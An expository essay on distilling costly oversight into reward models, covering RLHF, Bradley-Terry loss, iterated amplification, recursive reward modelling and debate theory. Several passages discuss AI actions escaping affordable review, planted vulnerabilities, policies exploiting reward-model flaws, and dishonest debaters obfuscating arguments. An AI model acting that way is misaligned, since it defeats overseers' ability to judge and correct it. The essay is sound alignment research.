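# Distilling Expensive Oversight into a Cheap Reward Model

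## Why costly oversight is turned into a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks that have no answer key. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but a person has to judge whether a short story is good or a research plan is sensible. People are slow, and a training run produces tens of thousands of outputs, so developers buy a limited number of judgments and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe as three steps: teach a language model to answer questions, train a reward model on human preferences, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

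The overseer is the process whose judgment the developer wants, such as an expert or a person working with AI helpers. Its verdict on an output is a score, a preference, or a ruling of correct or incorrect. The reward model learns to predict these verdicts. This is a form of distillation, the general practice of training a cheap model to reproduce the outputs of a costly process. A more careful overseer costs more per verdict, which strengthens the reason to distill, though the reward model may not retain the overseer's care.

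### One training update

The model in training is the policy. For each update the policy receives a prompt and writes several answers, and each answer that gets a reward is a rollout. Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves +0.4, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. These differences are the rollouts' advantages: how much better or worse than usual each answer was. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights, θ, by a rule that in simplified form reads:

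$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the rollout, A its advantage, and π the probability that the policy writes y in reply to x. The gradient term is the change in weights that would make y more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, so the policy becomes more likely to write the two better answers and less likely to write the two worse ones. The policy then writes new rollouts and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches. Most implementations also reduce the reward when the policy drifts from the model as it was before training. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge.

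The rule needs one number per rollout, whatever its source. An expert's score would work as well as a reward model's, and better if the expert judges better. But Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, considered it impractical for a user to give feedback on every interaction, because deep reinforcement learning needs so many of them. They proposed using a learned reward function instead.

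### Learning a score from verdicts

A typical reward model is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Its training data usually consist of preferences: a prompt, two answers, and a record of which one the overseer chose. To get from choices to scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It supposes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. With r for the reward model's score, and subscripts c for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one:

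$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the overseer preferred answer A to answer B, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69 percent chance that A wins, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, A's chance would be 31 percent and the loss would be 1.17. Training raises A's score relative to B's with a force equal to one minus the predicted probability that A wins, which is 0.31 for the correct ordering and 0.69 for the swapped one. Once A leads by 2, the probability is 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding ten points to both scores would change nothing. When the overseer gives verdicts of correct or incorrect instead of preferences, the reward model learns to output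 the probability that an answer is correct.

The loss depends on which response the overseer preferred, but not on why. An expert may have rejected B after an hour's work because a step in its third paragraph does not follow. If B was also shorter or more hesitant in tone, a reward model that had picked up on length or tone would lower its loss on this pair just as well as one that had found the error. Length and tone are then surface correlates, which are features that go along with good verdicts without being the reason for them.

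### Where costly verdicts come from

In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides who is right. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) describes the debaters as capable but untrusted. The hope is that a judge who could never have found the flaw in an answer alone can still recognize it once an opponent points it out. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which deliberately handicapped judges made better judgments when the debaters were more persuasive. Each verdict requires computing for both debaters and the judge's time to review the transcript.

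Amplification gives the overseer AI helpers that answer subquestions. Leike and colleagues use the example of training a model to write fantasy novels, where an unaided user would have to read a whole novel to produce one score. Helpers could summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, and the user would judge from their reports. The helpers can learn their narrower jobs by the same method. The paper relates this idea to iterated amplification, which uses people assisted by weaker models to train stronger ones. Help doesn't necessarily improve the user's judgment. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike described an OpenAI project that trained a model to point out bugs in code. The model missed fewer bugs than its baseline. People who judged solutions with the help of its critiques were somewhat more accurate on average,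 but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance.

Expert review, in which a specialist has enough time to judge the output, is the simplest of the three. Mallen and Belrose give the example of an AI that writes complex software. Telling secure code from subtly insecure code takes scarce skill, and each verdict costs more as the AI's code becomes less like code with known vulnerabilities.

### What it would cost to review everything

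Suppose a training run scores 100,000 rollouts, in 200 updates of 500 rollouts each, and an expert needs one hour to review each rollout properly. Suppose also that experts earn 100 dollars an hour and work 2,000 hours a year, and that training and running a reward model costs 20,000 dollars in computing. These prices are assumptions, but the number of rollouts has some basis in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), where getting the most out of direct training on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 scored samples. Ye and Benton could afford this only because a large language model acted as the expert.

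| | Expert scores every rollout | Reward model scores rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verdicts | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Expert working years | 50 | 1.5 |
| Expert pay (dollars) | 10,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Reward model computing (dollars) | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total (dollars) | 10,000,000 | 320,000 |

The label ratio, the number of verdicts bought per rollout scored, falls here from 1 to 0.03. The cheaper column leaves out the cost of checking that the reward model still agrees with the expert as the policy changes. In one set of experiments, Ye and Benton used 100 expert verdicts for this check after every 50 updates. At that rate, the run above needs another 400 hours, or 40,000 dollars, which still keeps the total under four percent of the cost of full review. But this calculation doesn't show that 3,000 verdicts are enough to train the reward model, and if they are too few, the run is wasted.

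### Too expensive, or too difficult

Scalable oversight is the search for ways of judging AI outputs that keep working as the systems get more capable. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that its more central use is to get better oversight from each hour of human time, because AI systems will take far more actions than people have time to study, even though a person could eventually understand most of them. Discussions of scalable oversight tend to leave this use out and start from cases where the AI does something so subtle that no person could tell whether it was good.

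Shlegeris argues that a project overseeing many actions can spend only a tiny part of its budget on reviewing each one, and that the amount of labor per action determines how subtle an action must be to escape detection. He expects much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape a review that consumed the project's whole budget, but very plausible that it would escape the review the project could actually pay for. He grants that for arbitrarily subtle actions there is no difference between "we can't afford to oversee it" and "we'd never be able to".

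A discussion under the post gives the example of an AI told to add a feature to a program. The AI writes code, runs tests and submits the change. The reviewer must rate the work and rule out a planted vulnerability, which can mean reading the tests, parts of the existing program and the full record of what the AI did. A good engineer can do all of this, but it takes an afternoon.

Expert review also delays training, whereas a reward model returns scores immediately. Shlegeris treats this delay as a separate problem from volume. In the example above, 50 experts working in parallel would need ten hours to score the 500 rollouts of a single update. At that rate, reviewing 200 updates would take 2,000 working hours, or a working year.

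The same post contains the best reason to doubt that distillation will always be necessary. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each reward, the best way to train them may be to buy far fewer labels and pay far more for each. If 3,000 rollouts were enough for the whole run, the experts could score every one for the price of the reward model's training set, and the reward model would be unnecessary. Mallen and Belrose took up his call for research on this trade-off. They trained language models on classification tasks with a mix of accurate labels and error-prone ones that cost a tenth as much. When the budget covered no more than 64 accurate labels, it was best to buy only the cheap kind. From 1,024 upward it was best to buy only accurate labels, and in between a mixture was best. On a general-knowledge test, up to 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably bring out what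 a model with 8 billion parameters knew, while 256 brought out most of what one with 70 billion knew. This is the trend Shlegeris had in mind, but Mallen and Belrose call their evidence for it weak, and results for a classifier learning from labels may not carry over to a policy learning from rewards. The trend would also make reward models cheaper to train, so it may reduce the figures in both columns of the table.

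Ye and Benton build on Shlegeris's distinction between two problems, which distillation handles differently. The first is that an overseer may judge any output well but be too expensive to judge them all. Distillation addresses this directly, and its success is easy to test by comparing the reward model's judgments with the expert's on fresh rollouts. The second is that some overseers need help to judge at all. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed studying these overseers on tasks where specialists succeed and unaided people fail, so that specialists can check whether the help worked. Such overseers reach a verdict through a process, such as questioning helpers or hearing a debater's rebuttals. A reward model that sees only the finished output has to reach the same verdict without that process, and it may be unable to, however many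 verdicts it trains on.

### Measuring what survives

The usual yardstick for a cheap substitute is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it to ask how well a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, which in general terms is:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{performance with the cheap method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{performance with the best available reward} - \text{baseline}}$$

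When an overseer is distilled, the best available reward is the original overseer's own score on every rollout. Ye and Benton found that training a small model directly on their expert's scores raised the quality of its short stories by 39 points out of 100. When the same small model did the grading, without training on the expert's scores, it recovered 8 percent of that gap, or about 3 points. On plans for research experiments, they used a different model as both policy and grader, and it recovered 39 percent of an 18-point gap, or about 7 points. A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 100 percent means that the policy matches one particular training run, which the researchers stopped early in this case because the outputs began to lose variety. It does not mean that the policy is as good as it could be, or that the expert was right.

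Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the reward model's scores keep rising while the overseer's own scores fall. It happens because the policy produces some outputs that the reward model scores too highly, and each further update makes them more common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the human, which let them plot the true score beside the learned one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes their curve: the gold score rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but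 that reward was the wrong thing to improve. He thinks RLHF can never fully escape the problem, because a learned reward is always an approximation. Leike and colleagues were more hopeful in 2018. They argued that a better reward model could in principle remove the loopholes, and that fresh feedback during training would let the user correct them as the policy found them, though they admitted that the problem might be the greatest weakness of their approach. If they are right, the remedy requires more verdicts, which raises the label ratio again.

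Three questions about distillation can therefore be tested empirically. The cost question is how many verdicts a developer must buy, including those for checks and corrections during training, before a policy trained on the reward model comes close to one trained on the overseer. The capability question is whether a reward model can reach the overseer's verdicts from the output alone, especially when a person could reach them only with a debate or a team of AI helpers. The faithfulness question is whether a reward model that agrees with the overseer is responding to the overseer's reasons, or to surface features that will stop correlating with quality once a policy starts to optimize for them.

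## Distillation in iterated amplification and in reward modelling

Iterated amplification is a training scheme that repeats distillation many times. Each round produces a fast copy that helps the overseer handle something harder in the next. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that no person can perform or judge unaided, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. A developer who trains a single reward model on one batch of careful verdicts carries out roughly one step of this scheme.

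### The human, the learner and the copy of the human

The scheme has a human expert, H, and a learner, X, a model that answers questions. Given a question, H asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues call this combination of human and learner Amplify^H(X). To decide which of two transit designs is better, for example, H might ask which costs less, which serves more people and what could go wrong with each. H would then weigh the answers, which takes value judgments as well as facts.

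X could learn directly from the answers of this amplified pair, but H would then have to take part in producing every training example. The scheme therefore includes another model, H′, which learns to imitate H. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
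3. H′ takes H's place and works with X to answer further sampled questions.
4. X trains by supervised learning to give the same answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

This amounts to two distillations. H′ is a fast copy of the human, and X is a fast copy of the human working with the helpers. The only purpose of imitating H is to save human labels. In that respect it resembles attempts to predict people's slow judgments, or semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward on only some episodes. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need much less data than a model that had to solve the whole task, because H′ only learns how to pick subquestions and combine subanswers. But H′ must predict how H would respond to X's subanswers, which change as X improves, so H must keep providing transcripts and H′ must be updated throughout training.

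At the start, X answers at random. H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can answer, and X learns to copy the resulting answers too. As this repeats, X can answer a growing range of questions. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H. X need not solve problems the way the team would, since the subquestions serve only to produce training data. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the two assumptions, that a person can break a piece of the task into smaller pieces and that a person can do the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

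### Five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five problems with known solutions so that they could check every answer. A hand-written program served as H. In the permutation task, X was given a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items and had to predict where an item would end up after many repetitions of it. To find the item's position after 13 shuffles, H queried X for its position after 6, queried X again for where an item in that position would be after 6 more, and looked up the last shuffle itself, which always returned the correct answer. The problems began at size 8 and grew toward 64 whenever X reached 85 percent accuracy on its training answers.

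| Task | Question for X | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after many shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
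| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | 24,000 |

For comparison, models trained on the true answers by ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, hundreds of times more than the largest number of queries in the table. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to generate the answers for X to copy.

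The saving in labels is real, but these tasks favor it because each decomposition is a short algorithm that H′ can learn almost exactly. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more queries. The experiments didn't test whether people can decompose messy problems, and they trained X only by imitation. For many important applications, Christiano and colleagues suspected that developers would instead learn a reward function from the amplified pair and train X to maximize it.

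### Copying answers or copying scores

Distillation by imitation produces a cheap model that gives the overseer's answers. Distillation by reward produces a cheap model that scores answers, and a policy then learns to write answers that score well. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, compared an imitation update with a reinforcement learning one. With M₁ for the current learner, M₂ for its amplified version, q for a question and a for an answer sampled from M₁, the reinforcement learning update is:

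$$\Delta\theta \propto M_2(\text{"How good is answer } a \text{ to } q\text{?"}) \; \nabla_\theta \log M_1(a \mid q)$$

This is the policy update from the previous section, with the amplified overseer's rating in place of the advantage. If M₂ has to rate every sampled answer itself, the overseer's work isn't reduced. A reward model trained on M₂'s ratings can rate the answers instead.

William_S argued that with perfect distillation and unlimited computing power, both updates produce the answer that M₂ rates highest. His imitation update, however, searched candidate answers for the best-rated one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was really reinforcement learning, and that true imitation would collect M₂'s own answers and train M₁ to reproduce them. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, made a related point about an amplified overseer that deliberately considers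 only a few options because a wider search might turn up something dangerous. An imitator should reproduce that restraint, but training a policy to maximize approval does not encourage it.

Shah was also unsure what reinforcement learning would mean in this setting, since each answer receives its reward immediately. Paul Christiano answered that reinforcement learning can serve as the distillation step, and that he usually mentions it as the intended procedure. A model that writes one word at a time still needs a reinforcement learning algorithm to learn from a score given only once the answer is complete. Iterated amplification and reward modelling are therefore closer than they appear in the 2018 experiments.

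Wei Dai objected that if M₂ has any exploitable weakness, long training will eventually sample an answer that exploits it and make that answer common, much as a policy over-optimizes a reward model. William_S agreed and thought his own imitation update had the same problem. He hoped that M₂ could use more compute on each answer as the number of samples grew, or could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but he called both hopes IOUs.

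Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked what each method would converge to if training were perfect. Imitation leads to a tree made up entirely of humans who consult one another. With approval as the signal, the tree also contains models, each maximizing the approval of a human who consults an earlier model, and its behavior is much harder to predict. Such models might offer good ideas that no human would have thought of, since people often find it easier to recognize a good idea than to produce one. They might also offer convincing but bad ideas, and if the flaws took years to show, the method would look better than it was. Hubinger noted that the all-human tree could be recovered if the overseer scored each answer by its distance from what he would have said before seeing it. Training on that score would give a policy little incentive to produce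 answers the overseer would not expect, whether good or bad.

### Ought's turn to evaluation

Ought, a research organization, ran experiments with human participants to test factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by breaking them into small pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that participants in the early experiments broke down the task itself. Ought then moved to factored evaluation, in which participants break down the job of judging an expert's work. Shah connected the change to distillation, explaining that factored cognition corresponds to imitation, because it produces answers to copy, and factored evaluation corresponds to reinforcement learning, because it produces a signal to optimize.

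Wei Dai saw this as a reason for pessimism. He would have been much more hopeful if developers used reinforcement learning only to make a model transparent to its overseers, and used ordinary supervised learning to train its answers. He argued that once a policy also optimizes the evaluation of its answers, it can exploit many kinds of flaws in that evaluation.

Ought's experiments did not settle whether factored evaluation works, even when no policy is trying to exploit it. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020) describes a test in which Ought wrote short, structured arguments for claims about movie reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants could tell some invalid arguments from valid ones by spotting implausible steps, but they disagreed a lot. Wei Dai later commented that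 the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no further updates.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. A user first trains an agent, A₁, on a simple task by giving feedback to a reward model. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂'s work on a broader task, and A₂ helps with A₃. For example, a user training an agent to write research papers would rely on a helper to check whether the agent ran the experiments correctly, reported them accurately and produced a new result. Each round distills an assisted person's verdicts into a reward model, which trains the next assistant.

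The recursion works only if each helper's job is simpler than the job it helps to evaluate. Leike and colleagues assume this holds because evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. They mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, though asking for an explanation along with the answer makes evaluation the easier task again. The user must also evaluate every aspect of the work, because a new agent may push any neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. One agent could propose a list of things to check, and another could point out what the list omits.

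Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling with training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning step by step. Imitation should make agents easier to interpret and trust, but they rarely outperform the person they imitate. In recursive reward modelling, users only have to judge outcomes, so the agent can find methods that its user would not have thought of.

### Summarizing whole books

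In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built a version of this with real people and models from the GPT-3 family. A program splits a book into about 200 passages, and the model summarizes each one. The model then summarizes groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the book. The program splits the text by a fixed rule, so the model never has to learn how to decompose a task.

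Training started at the bottom of this tree. People wrote summaries of passages, and the model learned to imitate them. People then compared the model's summaries of the same passage, and their choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Once the passage summaries were good enough, people could write and compare summaries at the next level by reading these summaries instead of the original chapters. The largest dataset had about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, which is more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks took. The same labor would therefore have covered at most 2,000 books.

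The experiment also directly compares imitation with reward, though only for passage summaries and with a 6-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues found that imitating 10,000 human summaries worked about as well as imitating 5,000 and then running reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons. With twice as many labels of each kind, the mixture clearly beat imitation. Each comparison took 1.8 minutes, while writing a summary took 6.5. Once the model could write a decent summary, comparisons were therefore a better use of human time than writing more summaries.

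The best model's book summaries earned a 6 on a seven-point scale in over 5 percent of cases and a 5 in over 15 percent. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's summaries were much worse on average. They also scored lower than the model's work on any single level of the tree, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. In one example of how these errors arise, the model saw only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and it reported a proposal of marriage.

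Labelers at higher levels could not have caught this mistake, because they judged each summary only against the summaries that went into it. Wu and colleagues thought that access to the original text might have reduced the accumulation of mistakes, but the extra text would have complicated the labeling and exceeded what their models could read. Labelers also agreed with one another less when the input summaries were incoherent, so mistakes at the bottom made judgments at higher levels less reliable. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on one small branch, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline and did not rule out a bug.

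"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" left out the distillation step of iterated amplification, which would have meant training a single model to go straight from a book to its summary. That model would have needed a much larger context window and saved little computation, since most of the computation went into summarizing individual passages.

### How losses could compound

The 2018 experiments show the same problem more clearly. X was always less accurate than the amplified pair it learned from. The pair was also slightly less accurate at each level of depth than X was one level shallower, because the pair needed several subanswers to be correct at once.

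A small calculation shows how fast such losses could grow. Assume that the overseer splits questions and combines subanswers perfectly, that every question needs two subanswers from the level below, and that one wrong subanswer spoils the result. Assume too that errors are independent, and that the learner fails to reproduce a fixed share ε of the pair's correct answers. If x is the learner's accuracy at level d, and the amplified pair makes no errors at level 0, then:

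$$x_0 = 1-\varepsilon, \qquad x_{d+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,x_d^2, \qquad x_d = (1-\varepsilon)^{2^{d+1}-1}$$

At level 5 the exponent is 63, the number of answers in the tree that must all be right.

| Level | 1% copying loss | 0.1% copying loss | 1% loss, overseer repairs 90% of wrong subanswers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 97.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
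| 3 | 86.0% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 53.1% | 93.9% | 98.8% |

A loss that is negligible in one round thus leaves the learner little better than a coin flip on yes-or-no questions after five more. The last column shows the effect of correction. If the overseer asks k subquestions and misses a share u of the wrong subanswers, then for small errors the learner's error rate e follows:

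$$e_{d+1} \approx \varepsilon + k\,u\,e_d$$

The error stays bounded when k times u is below 1, where k is the number of subquestions and u is the fraction of wrong subanswers the overseer misses. With two subquestions and one wrong subanswer in ten missed, the error levels off at about 1.25 percent. An overseer who asks ten subquestions has to catch more than nine in ten wrong subanswers to keep the error bounded.

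Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would accumulate or die out. They suggested using several agents together, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If such measures keep the errors bounded, they argued, one could prove by induction that the whole series of agents is aligned, by showing that each step preserves the alignment established in the last. Later rounds can also reduce the loss at its source by continuing to train the lower levels, as in the middle column of the table. In the book project, extra training on passages generally led to better summaries one level up.

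The assumption of independent errors is probably too optimistic, especially for distillation by reward. Training a policy on scores makes overrated kinds of answers more common, and if the same model answers all the subquestions, its mistakes may agree and appear to confirm one another. The overseer also could not detect the kind of error made in the *Pride and Prejudice* example, so u was close to 1 for such errors.

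Recent work finds that models that learn from their own outputs can improve or get worse over repeated rounds. *ReSAIL* (2026) studied agents that learn from versions of themselves with access to extra information. On text-based household tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters got worse over successive cycles under two existing methods. A modification that is more selective about which steps the model learns from led to gains over three cycles. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), repeated self-distillation can help up to a point even without new data, and self-improvement works best where a program can easily check the output, as in code and mathematics. No human overseer gains new helpers between rounds in this work, so it shows that repeated copying can fail, but not how often amplification would.

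### A reward model trained only once

Like H′ and X, an ordinary reward model reduces the number of expensive judgments needed but loses some accuracy in copying them. With only one round of distillation, that loss can't compound over later rounds.

The developer also gives up the improvement that later rounds could bring. In iterated amplification, the learner helps the overseer in the next round, so judgments can improve from round to round even though each learner is worse than the overseer it copies. The overseer's advantage can be small. Christiano and colleagues suggest that ten copies of the learner working together would provide a useful training signal even if they did only 10 percent better than one. A one-off reward model never helps its overseer, so the quality of its training verdicts is fixed when the developer collects them.

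The reward model also has a harder prediction to make than H′. To imitate a human judge who questions several helpers, H′ has to predict only the next subquestion, or the conclusion once it has the subanswers. X supplies the subanswers, and each question in the 2018 experiments took between 3 and 10 calls to each model. A scalar reward model has to predict the verdict from the finished output in one step. X has a similar task, but H′ can supply it with practically unlimited examples, while the reward model has only the verdicts in its training set. A developer could do the same for the reward model by training another model to imitate the judge's individual steps, running it with the helpers to produce many more verdicts, and training the reward model on those. This would replace human time with computing, though any bias in the imitation would affect all the new verdicts.

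Finally, H keeps supplying transcripts as X changes, whereas a developer who trains a reward model once gets no further corrections. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result by Ibarz and colleagues on Atari video games, in which a new agent over-optimized a frozen reward model and the agent's actual game score fell sharply. Wu and colleagues instead collected new comparisons from their labelers over many rounds, using summaries from the current best policy.

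## What theory says about learning a stronger overseer's verdicts

In iterated amplification, H′, the copy of the human, had an easier task than an ordinary reward model because it received the helpers' answers before producing its own. A developer who distills a judged debate must decide how much of the debate to include in the reward model's input. A transcript reader receives the whole debate and predicts which side the human judge would pick, while an answer-only model receives just the question and the answer and predicts how a debate about them would have ended.

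Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. They expected people to have too little time to judge every debate, so they suggested training models to predict the judge's decisions from the transcripts. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so these models could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. They compared this to the board game Go, where a novice can't tell whether a strong player's move is good but can watch two strong players finish the game and see who has the higher score.

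A reward model that reads debate transcripts saves the judge's time but not the debaters' compute, because every rollout still needs its own debate. A model that sees only the answer saves both, but in the Go analogy, it has to predict the winner of an unfinished game.

### A debate about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with counting the prime numbers below some large limit. With a limit of 1,024, the right answer is 172. Suppose Alice says 173 and Bob disputes it. Alice must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob points to the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left.

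| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 960 to 1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 992 to 1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 1,008 to 1,023 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,016 to 1,023 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,020 to 1,023 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,022 to 1,023 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,023 only | 1 | 0 |

Alice's two counts must add up to her previous total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. She ends up claiming that 1,023 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing it by 3. If she had given the correct total, 172, and told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

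A transcript reader has to check ten additions and test one number, while an answer-only model has to detect that the figure 173 is one too high. At this size, it might do so by counting. With a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, the transcript grows to only 100 halvings, but the count covers about 10³⁰ numbers. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would need on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps (about 10¹⁵).

### A fixed budget of computation

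Complexity theory makes the same point in general terms. Let H be a judge who can do only a modest amount of work, meaning that the number of steps grows as a polynomial in the length of the question. The problems H can solve alone form the class P. If one agent proposes a solution and H checks it, the pair can solve the problems in NP. A debate in which Alice makes one statement x about question q and Bob makes one reply y goes further. Alice can win if:

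$$\exists x \; \forall y : \; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

This means she has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for all". Irving and colleagues show that if the debate's length can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

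A scalar reward model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so the length of the input determines how much computation goes into a score. That computation is polynomial, like H's. If such models could match the outcome of perfect debate on every question, they would solve all of PSPACE with polynomial computation. Nobody has proved this impossible, but few theorists believe it is possible. Training on more verdicts wouldn't remove this limit, because training changes a network's weights, not the number of steps it takes. A generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, can spend more computation on hard cases. It could even write out arguments for both sides, as in a small debate.

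A transcript reader needs very little computation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any function a circuit of s logic gates can compute, a judge can correctly decide an idealized debate by inspecting log(s) + 3 bits of it. With logarithms to base 2, a circuit of about a million gates requires 23 bits.

The gap between the two kinds of reward model depends partly on how much computing power the debaters have. The PSPACE result assumes they have no limit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) instead requires that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with no such limit. An answer-only model allowed the same amount of computation as the honest debater could then do the debater's calculation and reach the verdict itself. The difficulty would be the amount of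 computation needed for each score. If a developer builds the debaters and the reward model from the same language model, the reward model may already contain much of the information the debaters use. The debate would still be useful, because a person can't follow that information until the debaters spell it out.

When debaters have limited computing, a dishonest one may build a long argument whose flaw neither side can find in reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with such obfuscated arguments by making Alice, who defends a claim, lose if her case depends too delicately on single pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so her opponent Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by picking at random.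 If she says that 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check them all. Under the paper's rules, he can instead object that her case is too sensitive to single papers.

When each paper's support needs its own debate, the chance of catching a lie shrinks at every level. If the chance is one in four per level, it falls to about 1 in 1,000 after five levels. Running the debate several thousand times still takes much less work than examining all 99⁵ pieces of evidence, which is over nine billion. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Scoring with an answer-only reward model involves no questions, so the model can match the debate only if it has learned regularities that make them unnecessary. The proof does not cover that case.

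### Only the cases that come up

The PSPACE result covers every possible question, including the hardest. A reward model only has to score the rollouts that turn up in training, which may be much easier. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of such hard problems. When a system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold did in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces.

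AlphaZero's success at Go supports this reply. Perfect play is out of reach, but AlphaZero, the program in Irving and colleagues' analogy, contains a network that estimates the winner from an unfinished position well enough to guide superhuman play. However, AlphaZero learned from millions of games against itself, and the rules determined the winner of each without human judgment. A developer who pays an expert to spend an hour on each verdict may have only a few thousand verdicts to train on.

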